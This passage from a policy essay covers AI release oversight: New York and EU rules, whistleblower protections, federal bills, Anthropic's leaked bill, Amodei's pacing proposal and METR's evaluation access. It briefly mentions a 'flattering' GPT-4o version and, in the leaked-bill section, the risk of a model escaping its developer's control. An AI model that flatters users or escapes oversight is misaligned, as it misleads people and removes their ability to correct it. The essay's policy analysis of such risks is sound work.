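New York's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The 72-hour rule will give the state a dated record of serious failures, but the law sets no tests or waiting period before a release.

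The EU's code of practice is more useful for checking releases because companies that sign it must send a dated report to an outside body, the AI Office. The report on a new model is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under the code the company should not go ahead with the model if that risk is unacceptable. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

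Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, applies whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public sees a summary of the report only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose in Europe, the AI Office could look up what the company had argued at the time, but everyone else would have to wait for the office to comment.

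#### Whistleblower protection

Several disputes about releases depended on facts that only employees knew. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Such agreements can hide a broken release promise better than any gap in a system card, because they discourage former employees from speaking. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

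California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. Because the act requires companies to follow their own frameworks, a violation can include skipping a release condition. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

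The act doesn't protect every witness. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees a backdated approval would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and an outside tester may not count as an employee. Neither law is designed for someone who goes to a newspaper first, as the Financial Times' eight sources did. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for instance if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time.

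#### Three bills in Congress

On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues compared the three main federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If the regulator published its decisions, the act would be the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, because they could compare the approval date with the date customers got access.

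The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that depended on the developer's size, including model cards, independent audits and incident reports. The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's revision would not, but it contains no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator would have fewer requirements to check a model against.

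The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet government standards. In the sponsors' announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that safety should never depend "on a company's promise". The bill would also cover the weeks of internal use before release, which release dates don't show. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Anthropic took 63 days to go from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5, so companies could launch several generations of models before the main duties applied.

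The White House has preferred voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Outsiders can check this from 1 January by asking each company to name its auditor, although hiring an auditor is only an early step towards a completed audit.

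#### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

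Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected most to the bill's process for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order could do to the company, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the bill did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

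Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. In June the government had cut off Fable 5 with a letter that, according to the company, gave no specific details of its concern. A court case would at least require the government to give reasons, and if the court published them, outsiders could see why a release had stopped. But an emergency order followed by a quick hearing would also require reasons, without leaving a dangerous model on sale during the case. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

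### Amodei's waiting period

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive took a different position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that federal law require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and limits on the pace of AI development. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

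The best-known part of the plan would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its *next* models. An agency could extend the wait, but the company could still sell the new model to customers on the first day. Separately, Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

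Lifland (2026) estimated the wait's effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in an AI model, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

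Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders can't see when the 14 days start or end, because the company finishes training the model and first uses it in research internally. The trigger, a model that "advances the frontier", also needs a definition. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The delay may have hurt the company, but outsiders can't confirm its length without knowing the original start date. In Lifland's model, this delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

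In the essay, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is almost impossible for outsiders to check, because it depends on a change in what the company's own leaders believe.

Evaluators inside the company could check when the 14-day wait starts and ends. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. The first results show how much outsiders would still have to take on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.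 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Every evaluator's contract should include that right. The company would have little excuse to redact the start and end dates of a waiting period, since they would hardly help competitors.

### Objections and replies

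Fixed waits can delay useful fixes. If OpenAI had needed to wait 30 days before changing GPT-4o in April 2025, hundreds of millions of people would have been stuck with the flattering version. Security teams also lose time when they can't use the best model to repair their systems. A rule could avoid the first problem by applying the wait only when a company widens access or adds abilities, and letting it withdraw a model or tighten a filter at any time. Restricted access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, solves much of the second. Updates that both fix a fault and add an ability are harder to handle. A company could release such an update immediately if it published its reasons the same day and an evaluator reviewed them afterwards.

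Rules can also favour large firms. Even the most basic audit would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which would burden a start-up far more than OpenAI. This is why New York uses a revenue threshold and the July version of the FRONTIER Act varied its duties by size. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a frontier model and still fall below the threshold. A threshold based on the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it would cover that laboratory and still exempt a small company that builds on someone else's model. The tools for checkable promises cost very little, and a start-up can publish a fingerprint or a dated change log in an afternoon.

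The most serious objection is that companies will promise less if someone can hold them to the details, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause once the promise looked likely to apply. When OpenAI wrote a document to satisfy California's law, it left out the order to halt development at its highest level of danger. A lawyer would probably advise Anthropic not to publish anything like the rewritten Mythos promise above.

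A law can reduce this problem by setting a minimum that companies can't negotiate away, as the SAFE AI Act would with government standards. Somebody has to reward companies for promising more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and that they settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. A hospital or ministry could apply the same idea to release promises. It would ask every supplier for its release conditions, its rule for changing them and the evidence it will publish, then write the answers into the contract. The supplier could not then change the terms by editing a web page, and it would owe the customer compensation if it opened a model early or switched off a promised safeguard.
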